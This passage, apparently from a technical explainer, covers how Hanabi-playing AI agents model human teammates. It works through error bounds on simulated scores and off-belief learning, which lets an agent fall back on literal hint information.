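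Miller and Sanchirico (1996) describe the condition as agreement on which events are possible. They also give another proof of convergence, which they think casts doubt on the relevance of the result. The doubt seems justified for a human teammate in Hanabi, because an agent can't verify that a person's way of playing is among its candidates, and a long-run guarantee doesn't cover the next 33 actions.

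The teammate may also change. The theorem still holds in that case, since a strategy can include a rule for learning, but the agent then needs candidates that learn the way the teammate does. People do change how they play Hanabi, and the repeat players in Eger and colleagues' experiment may have done so.

An agent can check whether its teammate's behavior has changed by comparing its log loss on the last ten or fifteen actions with its loss on earlier ones. It can also give less weight to old actions, multiplying each action's weight by 0.9 every time a newer one arrives. The total weight of all past actions then never exceeds that of ten new ones, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10. This lets the agent adapt to changes faster, but its estimates stay rough however many actions it sees.

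### How much a small error can cost

Suppose a model passes all these tests and is almost perfect. Its probabilities for the teammate's actions differ from the real ones by at most δ in every situation, meaning that no set of actions has a probability that is wrong by more than δ. We can then limit the difference between the score the agent expects from simulation and the score it gets:

1. Imagine two games with the same deck and the same agent, one with the real teammate and one with the model. On any turn where the two games have been identical so far, it is possible to draw the two actions together so that they match with probability at least 1 − δ.
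2. The teammate's actions therefore match on all *T* turns with probability at least (1 − δ)^*T*.
3. If they all match, the games are identical and so are the scores. If they don't, the scores differ by at most 25.

The expected scores therefore differ by at most

25 × (1 − (1 − δ)^*T*)

If the model is wrong by 2% on each of 30 turns, the scores could differ by up to 25 × (1 − 0.98³⁰), or 11.4 points. To guarantee a difference of less than one point, the error on each turn would have to be below 0.14%.

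The bound is twice as large for an agent that chose its own policy by simulation. The model may overestimate the chosen policy by 11.4 points and underestimate a better one by as much, so the agent could in principle score 22.7 points below the best it could have done with this teammate.

These figures are so high because the bound is calculated as if every mismatch could lose the team its whole score. In most positions, one unexpected hint loses far fewer points. If no single action by the teammate can change the expected final score by more than *c* points, the difference is at most δ*Tc*, which is 0.6 points when *c* is 1. But under the official rule, *c* can be very large once the team has made two mistakes.

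An agent can't establish by observation that δ is small either. Suppose a deterministic model has correctly predicted all 33 of a teammate's actions in a whole game. The true error rate could still be as high as 9%, at the 95% confidence level. The bound would then permit a difference of more than 23 points, so it would guarantee almost nothing about the next game. A designer has to rely on measured scores instead.

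### Falling back on literal information

When the conditions fail, the agent can stop interpreting its teammate's choices and keep only what the rules guarantee. *Off-Belief Learning* calls the result the grounded belief. For each possible hand *h*, it is

G(*h*) ∝ P(*h*) × Π P(*o*ₜ | *h*)

where P(*h*) comes from the shuffle and the product covers everything the agent has observed, such as which cards each hint touched. The formula has no factor for why the teammate chose that hint. In Hanabi, this amounts to the literal count from the first section.

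An agent can get the same belief by assuming that its teammate acts at random. But if it assumed this throughout, it would expect random moves in future too, and would see no point in giving hints. Off-belief learning therefore uses separate assumptions about the past and the future. The agent interprets all past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had produced them, and expects everyone to follow the policy it is learning, π₁, from now on. It values an action *a* at

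*Q*(*a*) = Σ P(*h*, given that π₀ produced the past actions) × *V*(*a*, *h*)

where the sum runs over the possible hands and *V*(*a*, *h*) is the expected score if the agent takes action *a*, its hand is *h* and all players follow π₁ afterwards.

If π₀ is random, the agents learn to play as well as they can using only literal information. They still give useful hints, because they expect a partner to act sensibly on what a hint literally conveys. For a given π₀ and a given amount of randomness in the new policy, there is provably only one possible π₁. Separate training runs should therefore produce compatible agents, which self-play does not ensure.

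An agent that plays this way gives up every inference from its partner's choices. In Osawa's first-turn example, it would leave the chance that the hinted card is the green 1 at 30% instead of raising it to 84%. Agents that learned to play this way averaged 20.92 points with copies of themselves, 3.7 fewer than the best search method of Lerer and colleagues. That is a modest loss for giving up conventions altogether, and the agents still scored well above Osawa's program, which simulated its partner.

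The method also restores some interpretation of a partner's actions in stages. At level 2, the agent treats past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them. If a partner passes up an action that would normally help, a level 2 agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason not to take it. Level 3 uses level 2 in the same way, and so on. Each of these levels simulates a teammate again, but a much simpler one than a self-play agent would assume, and one that sends no arbitrary signals for the agent to misread.

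The off-belief agent that did so well with the human proxies was a level 4 agent, so its success does not show that literal information alone is enough. *Off-Belief Learning* reports that level 1 agents cooperated better with a program trained on human games than earlier methods had, and that higher levels did better still. With experienced players, a simple and cautious model of the teammate seems to work better than none.

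Relying on literal information alone can also misjudge people. Fukushima and colleagues found that people's plays succeed far more often than literal counting predicts. An agent that falls back on literal information will often hold on to a card that its partner was asking it to play. In the earlier example, after two mistakes under the official rule, that delay loses about one point, while a failed play loses 18. With no mistakes, a missed play and a failed one lose the same number of points, and an agent that always falls back will miss points it could have won with even a rough model of its partner.
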